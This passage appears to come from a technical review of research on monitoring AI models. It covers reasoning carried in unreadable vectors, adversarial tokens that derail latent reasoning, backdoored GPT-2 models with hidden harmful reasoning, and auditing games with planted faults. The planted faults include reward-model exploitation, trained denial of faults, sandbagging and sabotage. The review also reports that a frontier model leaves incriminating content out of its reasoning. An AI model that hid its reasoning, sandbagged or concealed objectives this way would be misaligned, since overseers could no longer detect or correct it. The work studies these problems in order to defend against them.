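Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps that doesn't pass through something people can read, makes it possible to compare these designs. The full measure counts elementary operations, but counting layers is enough to show the difference:

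| Model | Longest unreadable chain | Example with 22 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with L layers | L | 22 |
| Same model looped k times | k × L | 44 with 2 loops |
| Same model feeding back m vectors | (m + 1) × L | 154 with 6 vectors |

The last row has m + 1 because the model needs one pass to produce the first vector and another pass for each vector it feeds back. With 1,000 vectors, the chain would be 22,022 layers long.

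These figures assume that nobody can read the vectors. If people could read each one reliably, the chain would start again at every vector and its length would fall back to 22. The safety case against continuous thought therefore depends partly on whether people can read the vectors, which three studies in 2026 tried to find out.

### Do the models need their vectors?

Reading a vector is of little use if the model ignores it. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed all the vectors from trained copies of GPT-2 to test whether the models used them. The tests covered school arithmetic and a logic task in which the model has to follow a chain of statements such as "every cat is a mammal" to decide which category something belongs to.

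They also trained two comparison models. One used COCONUT's training stages but had fixed "thought tokens" in place of the vectors, so nothing fed back from one position to the next. The other was a COCONUT model that sometimes saw examples from other training stages. The table gives accuracy with the vectors or thought tokens, then without them.

| Model | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
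| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Fixed thought tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| COCONUT with mixed stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |

COCONUT and CODI clearly relied on their vectors for arithmetic but not for logic. The mixed-stage model did better at arithmetic without its vectors, possibly because it could still write out its steps.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached the same conclusion about logic by stopping the reasoning early. They trained GPT-2 and the larger Llama-3.2-1B. On two logic datasets, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six. Models that reasoned in words needed between 47 and 98 per cent of their steps.

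The researchers then trained models that could each answer immediately, write out their steps or use vectors, so that all three methods had the same training data. On the logic tasks, COCONUT models were exactly as accurate when they answered immediately as when they used vectors, and CODI models were within 0.4 percentage points. Earlier researchers had credited COCONUT's success on logic to the vectors, which they thought let the model explore several paths at once. That success probably came from training on the written solutions instead.

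### Can people read the vectors?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the logit lens to list the words that each vector in the arithmetic models makes most likely. For the problem about Carmen's puzzles, a COCONUT model's vectors gave 30, then 40, then 70, with some meaningless items in between.

They wrote a program to search the top ten words at each vector for a complete correct solution. When the program could also use numbers from the question, it found one for between 65 and 93 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model. It found randomly chosen solutions to other problems at most 8 per cent of the time, so chance matches can't explain the result. Without numbers from the question, the share dropped to between 8 and 17 per cent in three of the four models, because their vectors mostly held intermediate results rather than whole equations.

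The program needed the right solution in advance, which a developer would not have for a new problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore designed another method that guesses which calculation a vector represents and tests the guess by changing a number in the question. If Carmen did 4 crosswords instead of 3, the vector that decoded to 30 should now decode to 40. In the most readable model, they could verify a full solution for 93 per cent of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three tests, and for 67 per cent if it had to pass all three. The share was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so an unreadable computation might signal that the answer is wrong.

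This still doesn't show that the model uses the number people can read. The test changes the question rather than editing the vector directly, so the number in the vector could change to match the right result even if the model computes its answer another way. The Dallas experiments had the same problem with "Texas" at the last word of the prompt. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

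Aswal and colleagues found a more specific reason for doubt. The model with fixed thought tokens produced the same patterns. Its tokens gave correct intermediate results even more often than CODI's vectors did, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 5 percentage points, compared with 16 for CODI. The readability of the results was therefore a poor indicator of how much the model needed them. On logic problems, the fixed-token model also showed the pattern that earlier researchers had interpreted as a search through several paths.

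The comparison shows that a readable result doesn't have to come from feeding vectors back. The readings could still be true, because a model could calculate 30 at a thought token without any feedback and then use it.

### What happens when researchers change the vectors

Chang and colleagues, the most optimistic of the three teams, worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They describe the vectors as faithful, compressed records of reasoning steps. Part of their evidence is that a simple linear map brought the vectors much closer to the activations of a model writing out the same steps. The top-ranked word for a vector also matched the written step 38 per cent of the time.

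They also changed the vectors and recorded how often the model's answer changed:

| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first vector | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards the answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early vector to make the right answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Replace all the vectors with those from another problem | 2.5% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that early vectors are critical, but removing every vector left about nine in ten answers unchanged. The two targeted edits show that people can steer the model through its vectors, but not what the vectors normally represent, because the researchers chose the edits for their effect on the answer.

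The transplant experiment gives the weakest support. In 48.3 per cent of transplants, the model moved towards the other problem's answer, but about half would do so if small shifts went up or down at random. Chang and colleagues argue that the transplant transfers a reasoning plan, because the rate was only 30 per cent when they transplanted written reasoning.

Aswal and colleagues got a much stronger result from a similar experiment on GPT-2. They gave the model one arithmetic problem and replaced the activations at all the vector positions with those from another problem. In COCONUT and CODI, this did more to restore the other problem's answer than copying the activations from that problem's question. It had no effect on logic problems. The two teams used different models and copied activations at different points in the computation, which may explain the difference in their results.

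Aswal and colleagues also looked for the directions in each vector that most affected the model's error. Removing those directions made all the models worse at arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. On logic problems, removing them had no effect, but amplifying them by as much as 100 times changed some answers. The team concludes that a vector's influence is a matter of degree. The arithmetic result is good evidence that the effect is concentrated in those directions. The logic result is less convincing because an edit that strong can activate a pathway the model would never use by itself.

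The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the readings mean. All three teams found interpretable content, and the two that compared tasks found that small models use their vectors much more for arithmetic than for logic. The evidence that a model follows the steps people can read in its vectors is still mainly resemblance. A better test would be to repeat the Texas experiment with numbers, changing 30 to 20 inside a vector and checking whether Carmen's total drops from 70 to 60.

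### A larger model with readable vectors

Google DeepMind researchers ran a different kind of test on a much larger model. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied a model that writes a whole block of text at once. It begins with random tokens and revises the entire block in up to 48 steps. After each step, it passes on the current tokens and one vector for each position:

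vector = sum over all words of (probability of the word × vector for the word)

If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the vector is 0.7 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.3 times the vector for "dog". The model can therefore represent several options at once without any of them appearing in the text.

The researchers calculated an upper bound on opaque serial depth for DiffusionGemma and for Gemma 4, the ordinary model it comes from. The bound is 21,235 operations for Gemma 4. For DiffusionGemma, it is 608,016 if nobody can read what passes between steps, which is 28.6 times as many. If people can read it, the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times as many as for Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma normally stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the 608,016 figure would be about a third as high in normal use.

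Engels and colleagues tested which figure was more appropriate by removing most of the information from the vectors. They kept only the eight most likely words at each position, or only those with a probability of at least 3 per cent. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The words they kept were mostly guesses at the final text, especially under the 3 per cent rule.

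This is better evidence than finding a readable number in a vector, because it shows that the model can do without the rest. But the missing information could still matter on a rare task, even if average scores are good. Researchers could also understand each intermediate state without understanding how the model gets from one to the next. DiffusionGemma can change any word at any step, and later words can influence earlier ones. Even so, Engels and colleagues found that its reasoning was about as useful to a monitor as Gemma 4's.

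They attribute part of the result to the formula above, which builds every vector out of word vectors. COCONUT has no such constraint, and a model with a different design or a lot of training on final answers alone could develop vectors that are much harder to read.

### Changed and hostile inputs

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked how easily someone could mislead these models. They tested five models that solve arithmetic problems and three that answer questions about pictures. For the arithmetic models, they used each model's parameters to find a few tokens that would lead it to a wrong answer when placed before the unchanged question. The table gives accuracy on one set of school arithmetic problems, with five added tokens.

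| Model | Form of reasoning | Original question | With added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Words | 77% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Words | 41% | 25% |
| CODI | Vectors | 56% | 4% |
| PCCoT | Vectors | 48% | 1% |
| SIM-CoT | Vectors | 43% | 1% |
| CoLaR | Vectors | 27% | Under 1% |
| RoT | Vectors | 24% | 4% |

The tokens greatly changed the vectors as well as the answers. The models were also less accurate when the researchers added irrelevant sentences containing numbers, without using the parameters. These sentences are closer to the unfamiliar input a model might receive by accident.

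The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of using vectors. CODI was trained specifically on arithmetic, while the Llama model in the table is a general assistant. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained the same Llama model to write out arithmetic steps, it scored 59 per cent, so the version that scored 41 per cent evidently lacked equivalent training. Narrow training could itself have made the vector models fragile. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to attack models trained to solve the same problems in words.

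The picture models failed for a different reason. Tiny changes to the pixels reduced one model's accuracy from 72 per cent to less than 1, and reduced the accuracy of a comparable model that reasons in words from 42 to 9. When Chen and colleagues replaced the picture models' vectors with zeros, accuracy hardly changed. The vectors had little effect on the answers, so monitoring them would probably not have revealed the cause of the errors.

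### Detecting harmful reasoning in vectors

A model could also reason about something harmful in its vectors and then give a harmless answer. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained GPT-2 to do this, using 12,000 stories about everyday moral choices. One marker in the prompt made the model follow immoral reasoning but still choose the moral action. A second marker had no effect alone, but the model was meant to choose the immoral action when both were present.

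The training mostly worked. The model chose the moral action more than 91 per cent of the time with no marker or only one, and the immoral action 87.6 per cent of the time with both. Ramjee could therefore identify the hidden state by what happened after adding the second marker, without interpreting any vectors.

He then trained a probe on each of the model's six vectors to distinguish prompts with both markers from prompts with only the second. Ramjee tested the probes on a harder comparison, between prompts with only the first marker and prompts with none, where the model's answers were almost the same. The probe on the first vector was right 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell steadily to 58.3 per cent at the sixth vector. Ramjee suggests that the model plans the harmful action early and suppresses it later, so monitors should concentrate on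 early vectors.

A simpler explanation is that the probe only detected traces of the first marker. That would be enough for it to do well, because the marker was present in one group and absent from the other in both the training data and the test. The traces might also be strongest in the first vector and fade later. The names Alice and Bob caused a similar problem in the quirky-model experiments. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could add a marker that doesn't affect the reasoning and see whether the probe still raises an alarm.

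Ramjee also notes that a natural failure may look quite different from one a researcher has trained into a small model. A developer would have no markers for collecting examples for a probe. Activation verbalizers, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, could in principle help here.

### How far this applies to leading models

Most of these experiments used models with about 100 million to a billion parameters, trained on one task using around six vectors. Leading models are far larger and work on much longer tasks, and most still reason in words, as Engels and colleagues point out. The experiments show what can go wrong when a model stops writing its steps, but not how often it would happen in a commercial system.

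The question became more urgent in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also called looping, in GPT-6 Astra. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read.

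OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and did not deny that the model used looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping, but points out that Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

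If the figure is right, Astra belongs near the second row of the table of depths, not the third. At that depth, looping alone is little reason for alarm. The online essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a model that runs 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than one that runs 64 layers once, and perhaps slightly easier, because reusing the same parameters limits what the model can compute.

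However, a factor of two can still matter. The same essay cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without writing anything down, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the tasks about six times as long. According to the essay, the estimate is uncertain, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

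Critics worried more about what might come next. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Pachocki's statement would still be true even if OpenAI could later increase the number of loops with little extra training. Geoffrey Irving said the circuit complexity experts he had consulted thought a limit on depth was useful only if it was very low. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to help create an industry standard.

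It is unclear whether they would gain much by doing so. The essay describes an experimental 3.5-billion-parameter model that averaged 32 loops in training and could run with 64. But Ouro used only four, and the largest published looped model the essay mentions, the 20-billion-parameter Loopie, used two. At that scale, adding parameters may be a better use of computing power than adding loops. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this also holds for their models.

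Leading models can already do more without written reasoning than earlier models could. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without showing any work. Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. AISI also found that newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

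The increase from 6 to 40 minutes is close to the sixfold estimate for doubling a model's layers, but this is probably a coincidence. AISI compared Astra with models newer than GPT-4, and their depths are not public. Better training could also have caused the increase.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) concludes that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

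OpenAI reports the same trend in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, where it acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

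The companies and their critics still disagree about how much the architecture contributes. Pachocki attributed the decline to causes that don't depend on changes in architecture. But OpenAI researchers later studied the company's models from GPT-5 to Astra, and according to the Russian business publication Инк, they identified architecture as one cause, along with greater capability, training methods and efforts to save computing power. Developers can sometimes get the same performance from a smaller model that writes long reasoning as from a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation to do the same work.

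Raschka suggests a more reassuring explanation, that reasoning gets shorter because a capable model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. That may well explain part of the change, but a person checking the model still has less to read. OpenAI says the results make it more important to develop ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

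## Blind audits of models with planted faults

If a team examines a commercial model and finds nothing wrong, it can't tell whether the model is sound or the examination was too weak. Blind audits, also called auditing games, remove this uncertainty because one team plants a known fault in the model and can score the investigators' report against it. Researchers can also give investigators different tools for the same model and measure how much each tool helps.

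### A model that exploits its grader

Marks and colleagues ran the first large audit of this kind in March 2025. The fault they planted in a language model was a hidden objective to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly, even when this served users badly. Reward models are the programs that score a language model's answers during training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how training planted the fault in a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model first trained on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught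 the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. It is less clear how much interpretability contributed, because success depended heavily on access to the training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a follow-up that used AI agents as auditors. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder worked mostly as a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating text.

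### Fifty-six faulty models

Testing tools on one model with one fault can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained four models to show each one. They trained two of the four on example conversations and the other two on documents describing the behaviour. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to deny the behaviour. They trained half of the models only on examples of good denials. For the other half they also penalised confessions, and adding the penalty worked better.

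The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model being audited and sometimes had one extra tool. It finished each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The table gives the average success rate over all 56 models, with 16 audits of each.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
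| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of its reply. None of these techniques requires examining the model's internals. They worked better than plain chat only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts, because the agent used them poorly on its own.

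The five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The same tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models trained with penalties for confessing.

A sparse autoencoder helped the agent in one case, with a model that opposed AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose active features included AI governance and criticism of government. It did better with prefilling and a helper model, identifying the behaviour in 15 audits.

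The agent sometimes had good evidence and still didn't reach the right answer. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results into its programs. The autoencoder revealed features for competitive programming, yet the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty made some models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. A low score in the table may therefore reflect a weakness in the agent, and a stronger agent might do better with the same tool.

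### Audits that include innocent models

Every model in AuditBench has a fault, so its success rates don't measure how often auditors wrongly accuse a model without one. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this in a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which proved that they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine.

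The investigators first spent up to 160 hours on the five models without permission to train them. They classified one correctly, missed one sandbagging model, and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but they also flagged unusual behavior in models that weren't sandbagging. Training a model on a single correct answer worked better, restoring the full performance of both sandbagging models. But this training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do could still use this method, since the false alarms would do no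 harm.

After the game, the institute's researchers tried sparse autoencoders and several other methods, but found no strong evidence that these would have let the investigators win. They could not estimate error rates because the trial and final games included ten models in total and a single team of investigators.

Faults are easier to find when nobody has trained the model to hide them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit on three models that would sabotage the company but had not been trained to hide it, and on two that would not. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the other models.

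### Translating activations into sentences

A sparse autoencoder gives an auditor a list of active features to interpret. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, gives a written description of an activation instead. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives a single activation, inserted into its prompt where a word's vector would normally go, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor reads only this explanation and tries to reproduce the original list of numbers. Training reduces

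reconstruction loss = average of ‖original activation − reconstructed activation‖²

where ‖ ‖² means squaring the difference at each number in the list and adding up the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to the same length.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary training on pairs of explanations and activations. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the loss depends on which words it chooses. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the verbalizer's starting point helps keep the text readable.

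An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Opus which features a language model would probably be using there to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Opus is given only the text, so its summaries are informed guesses about the activation.

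The researchers measure progress by the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − reconstruction loss / loss from always guessing the average activation

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.15, the reconstructor recovers 70% of the variation in the activations. This share is usually about 30% to 40% after the training on summaries. It reached 60% to 80% by the end in the models the researchers tested, so the text still fails to capture 20% to 40% of the variation.

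### Why the explanations can be false

The loss does not measure whether an explanation is accurate. If a passage is about Korean historical records, wrongly claiming that it cites the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular chronicle, could still help the reconstructor find roughly the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this exact error, and they report that invented details were common and did not become rarer with further training.

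Claims about the general theme of a passage were right more often than names or supposed quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy for checking individual claims. These findings cover only claims about the input text, and a claim that the model suspects it is being tested can't be checked against that text.

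Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a false description can contain enough too. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether one released autoencoder's own reconstructor could distinguish these cases. An activation's explanation scored higher than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. In 35 comparisons with copies of itself that had one false claim added, it scored higher only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result may be no better than chance. Denamganaï counted the original explanations as true, but they may also have contained false claims, which could have made the two versions harder to distinguish.

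The verbalizer and reconstructor could also have developed a private code, in which words no longer mean what they appear to mean. Neither team found much sign of this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction accuracy fell only slightly.

They also showed that an explanation can describe something the model uses. When a model had finished the first line of a couplet, the explanation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house". Like the swap of Texas for California, this is better evidence than an explanation that only sounds plausible,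 but it supports only the part they edited.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims in the autoencoders' explanations by using a language model to reward true statements and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. They also found that longer training can make an autoencoder less useful even as its reconstructions improve. After the first 100 rounds, explanations of the open model Qwen3-8B became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem.

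An auditor worried about unfamiliar inputs needs to know what a model would do if the prompt were different. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests methods for predicting this. One claim was that a model would start or stop misstating a function's range if the function's parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min". The researchers made such edits and counted a claim as true if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed by 15 points or less. According to Bazzani and Mossing, using natural language autoencoders or several other methods that read activations predicted the results no better than using the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do with a different prompt.

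### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. The tasks were to answer questions about the instructions the model had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and give the words just before or after the point where the activation was taken.

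Researchers tested the oracles on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The researchers warn that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little evidence.

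An oracle is useful when an auditor already has a question, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by 10 per cent. A natural language autoencoder takes no question, so its output can include subjects the auditor hadn't thought of and can't be a guess based on the question's wording. Researchers can also train it on any text, whereas oracles need examples with known answers.

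Both methods may tell an auditor less about the model than they appear to. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could recover the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. Explanations from natural language autoencoders sometimes quote the input too. The autoencoders also require a lot of compute. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

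### Auditing the grader-exploiting model again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model from the March 2025 audit, this time with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models, not just notice the chocolate. The agent could always talk to the model, and the researchers varied what else it could use. They trained the natural language autoencoder, and a sparse autoencoder used for comparison, on general text that did not include the Oxford documents.

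| Training data the agent could search | Adding the natural language autoencoder | Adding the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| Only the early training text, including the Oxford documents | No gain, because searching worked well | No reliable gain |
| All of it | More successes | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful audit without access to the training data, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read explanations of the activations across the reply. Some explanations described the behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none that linked the chocolate to reward models.

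Agents that could search all the training data did worse than those limited to the early text, because they assumed the fault came from later training and looked mostly there. The limited agents searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. A plain text search is therefore hard to improve on when the cause is written in the data and the auditor looks in the right place, but natural faults seldom come with a document that describes them.

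The result without training data is the most impressive, but the researchers had advantages that an ordinary auditor would lack. Earlier work had shown which layer represented reward-model bias, so they read activations there. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced text that often mentioned individual preferences but never mentioned reward models. The researchers also changed an existing marking scheme to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which the old scheme had undervalued.

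The verbalizer also began as a copy of the faulty model, so its parameters contained what that model had learned from the Oxford documents. Its mention of reward models might have come partly from those parameters rather than from the activation. The result depended on the layer, though, which suggests that the activation mattered. An auditor who only needs a lead can use the explanation either way, but it is weaker evidence about the model's latent reasoning if part of it came from the verbalizer's parameters.

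The autoencoder helped agents explain the preferences but not find more of them. A method that did uncover more came from Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026). In *Introspection Adapters*, they fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that made each copy describe its own behaviours. With the add-on attached, a replica of the grader-exploiting model gave answers that revealed 16 of the 52 preferences, compared with 2 before. None of its answers revealed that it was trying to please a reward model, so the method did not explain the preferences.

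On AuditBench, agents with the add-on succeeded 59 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for the next best tool in the same comparison. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for text completion with a helper model, so the add-on's lead may be very small. With the add-on, the institute's sandbagging models also claimed to sandbag in 33 per cent of replies, compared with 15.8 per cent for similar models that weren't sandbagging. This difference is a useful hint, but a poor basis for concluding that any one model is sandbagging.

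### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Most planted faults come from training on many examples of the same thing, and this leaves marks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues measured them in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran 33 fine-tuned models and the originals on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and for each of the first five tokens calculated

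trace = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

The trace revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and when the researchers converted its trace into words, the top results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the trace to a model's activations made the model produce text similar to its fine-tuning data.

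An agent given the traces and five exchanges with each model identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. With the traces alone, it managed 82 per cent. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39 per cent, even with 50 exchanges.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. In support of this, undoing the change in that direction made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of the three better at predicting ordinary text.

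Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces substantially, even with one unrelated sample for every ten about the planted subject. With equal amounts, no agent could reliably identify more than the general subject. But in one small model, mixing also weakened the false beliefs the researchers were trying to plant. The kind of broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. A tool that does well on a narrowly trained model may therefore fail on a commercial model trained on thousands of subjects.

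AuditBench fits this pattern but doesn't prove the cause. Its models trained on example conversations were harder to audit than those trained on documents, and half of those conversations had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Traces can't explain every success, because the models with secret words that Karvonen and colleagues used had 90 per cent general chat in their training data.

In other ways, planted faults can be harder to find than natural ones. The institute's red team chose its models and tests to defeat the investigators, which nobody does when a fault arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues note that their models had learned to sandbag directly, whereas a model that worked out for itself when to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning. But such a model might also resist attempts to expose it, making it harder to catch.

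A more basic difference between planted faults and natural faults on unfamiliar inputs is that training a fault into a model gives it something to report. The grader-exploiting model was trained on descriptions of its fault, and the AuditBench models were trained to exhibit theirs. The one-layer parentheses models had only a leftover circuit that nobody had trained them to use on unfamiliar strings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some of the information in its activations into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

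Shenoy and colleagues came closer to testing faults that arise naturally by using behaviours planted in the original model before they trained the add-on, though they tested only two. Models described these behaviours in 8 to 10 per cent of replies, compared with 22 to 26 per cent when the researchers planted the same behaviours after training it. Without the add-on, the models never described them.

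## Reports from checks on commercial models before release

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Nobody had planted this fault, so Anthropic could try its tools on one that arose naturally. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it answered in Russian when someone wrote, entirely in English, that they couldn't sleep at three in the morning and were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

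The model's activations pointed to Russian before it reached "vodka", the obvious clue in the message. The message begins "Mom is sleeping in the next room". At "next", an activation oracle already described the text as opening with Russian, and a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active. At "sitting", also before "vodka", the oracle described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian.

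Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the same case with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. They replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They then searched the explanations for language names in five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the eventual reply appeared in the explanations long before the model wrote anything in it. Other foreign languages rarely appeared, so the mentions were not just random.

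The guess appeared early and persisted, which suggested that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such data could reduce its error by picking up traces of the original language in the English text. The researchers later found training examples that matched this description.

The fault resembles the skin-cancer classifier's reliance on ink marks, because the malformed examples rewarded the wrong rule. But those examples didn't determine which English prompts the model would treat as translations. A tired native English speaker who writes in fragments may produce text much like a translation from Russian, and the model's answer to that person depended on cues that nobody had chosen.

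People had seen the Russian replies before researchers used interpretability to explain them. Someone who thought to search the training data for English questions with non-English answers could have found the cause without looking inside the model, but the internal evidence made that search an obvious thing to try. Researchers could confirm the explanation by retraining the model without the malformed examples and checking whether it stops switching languages.

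### Two answers in competition

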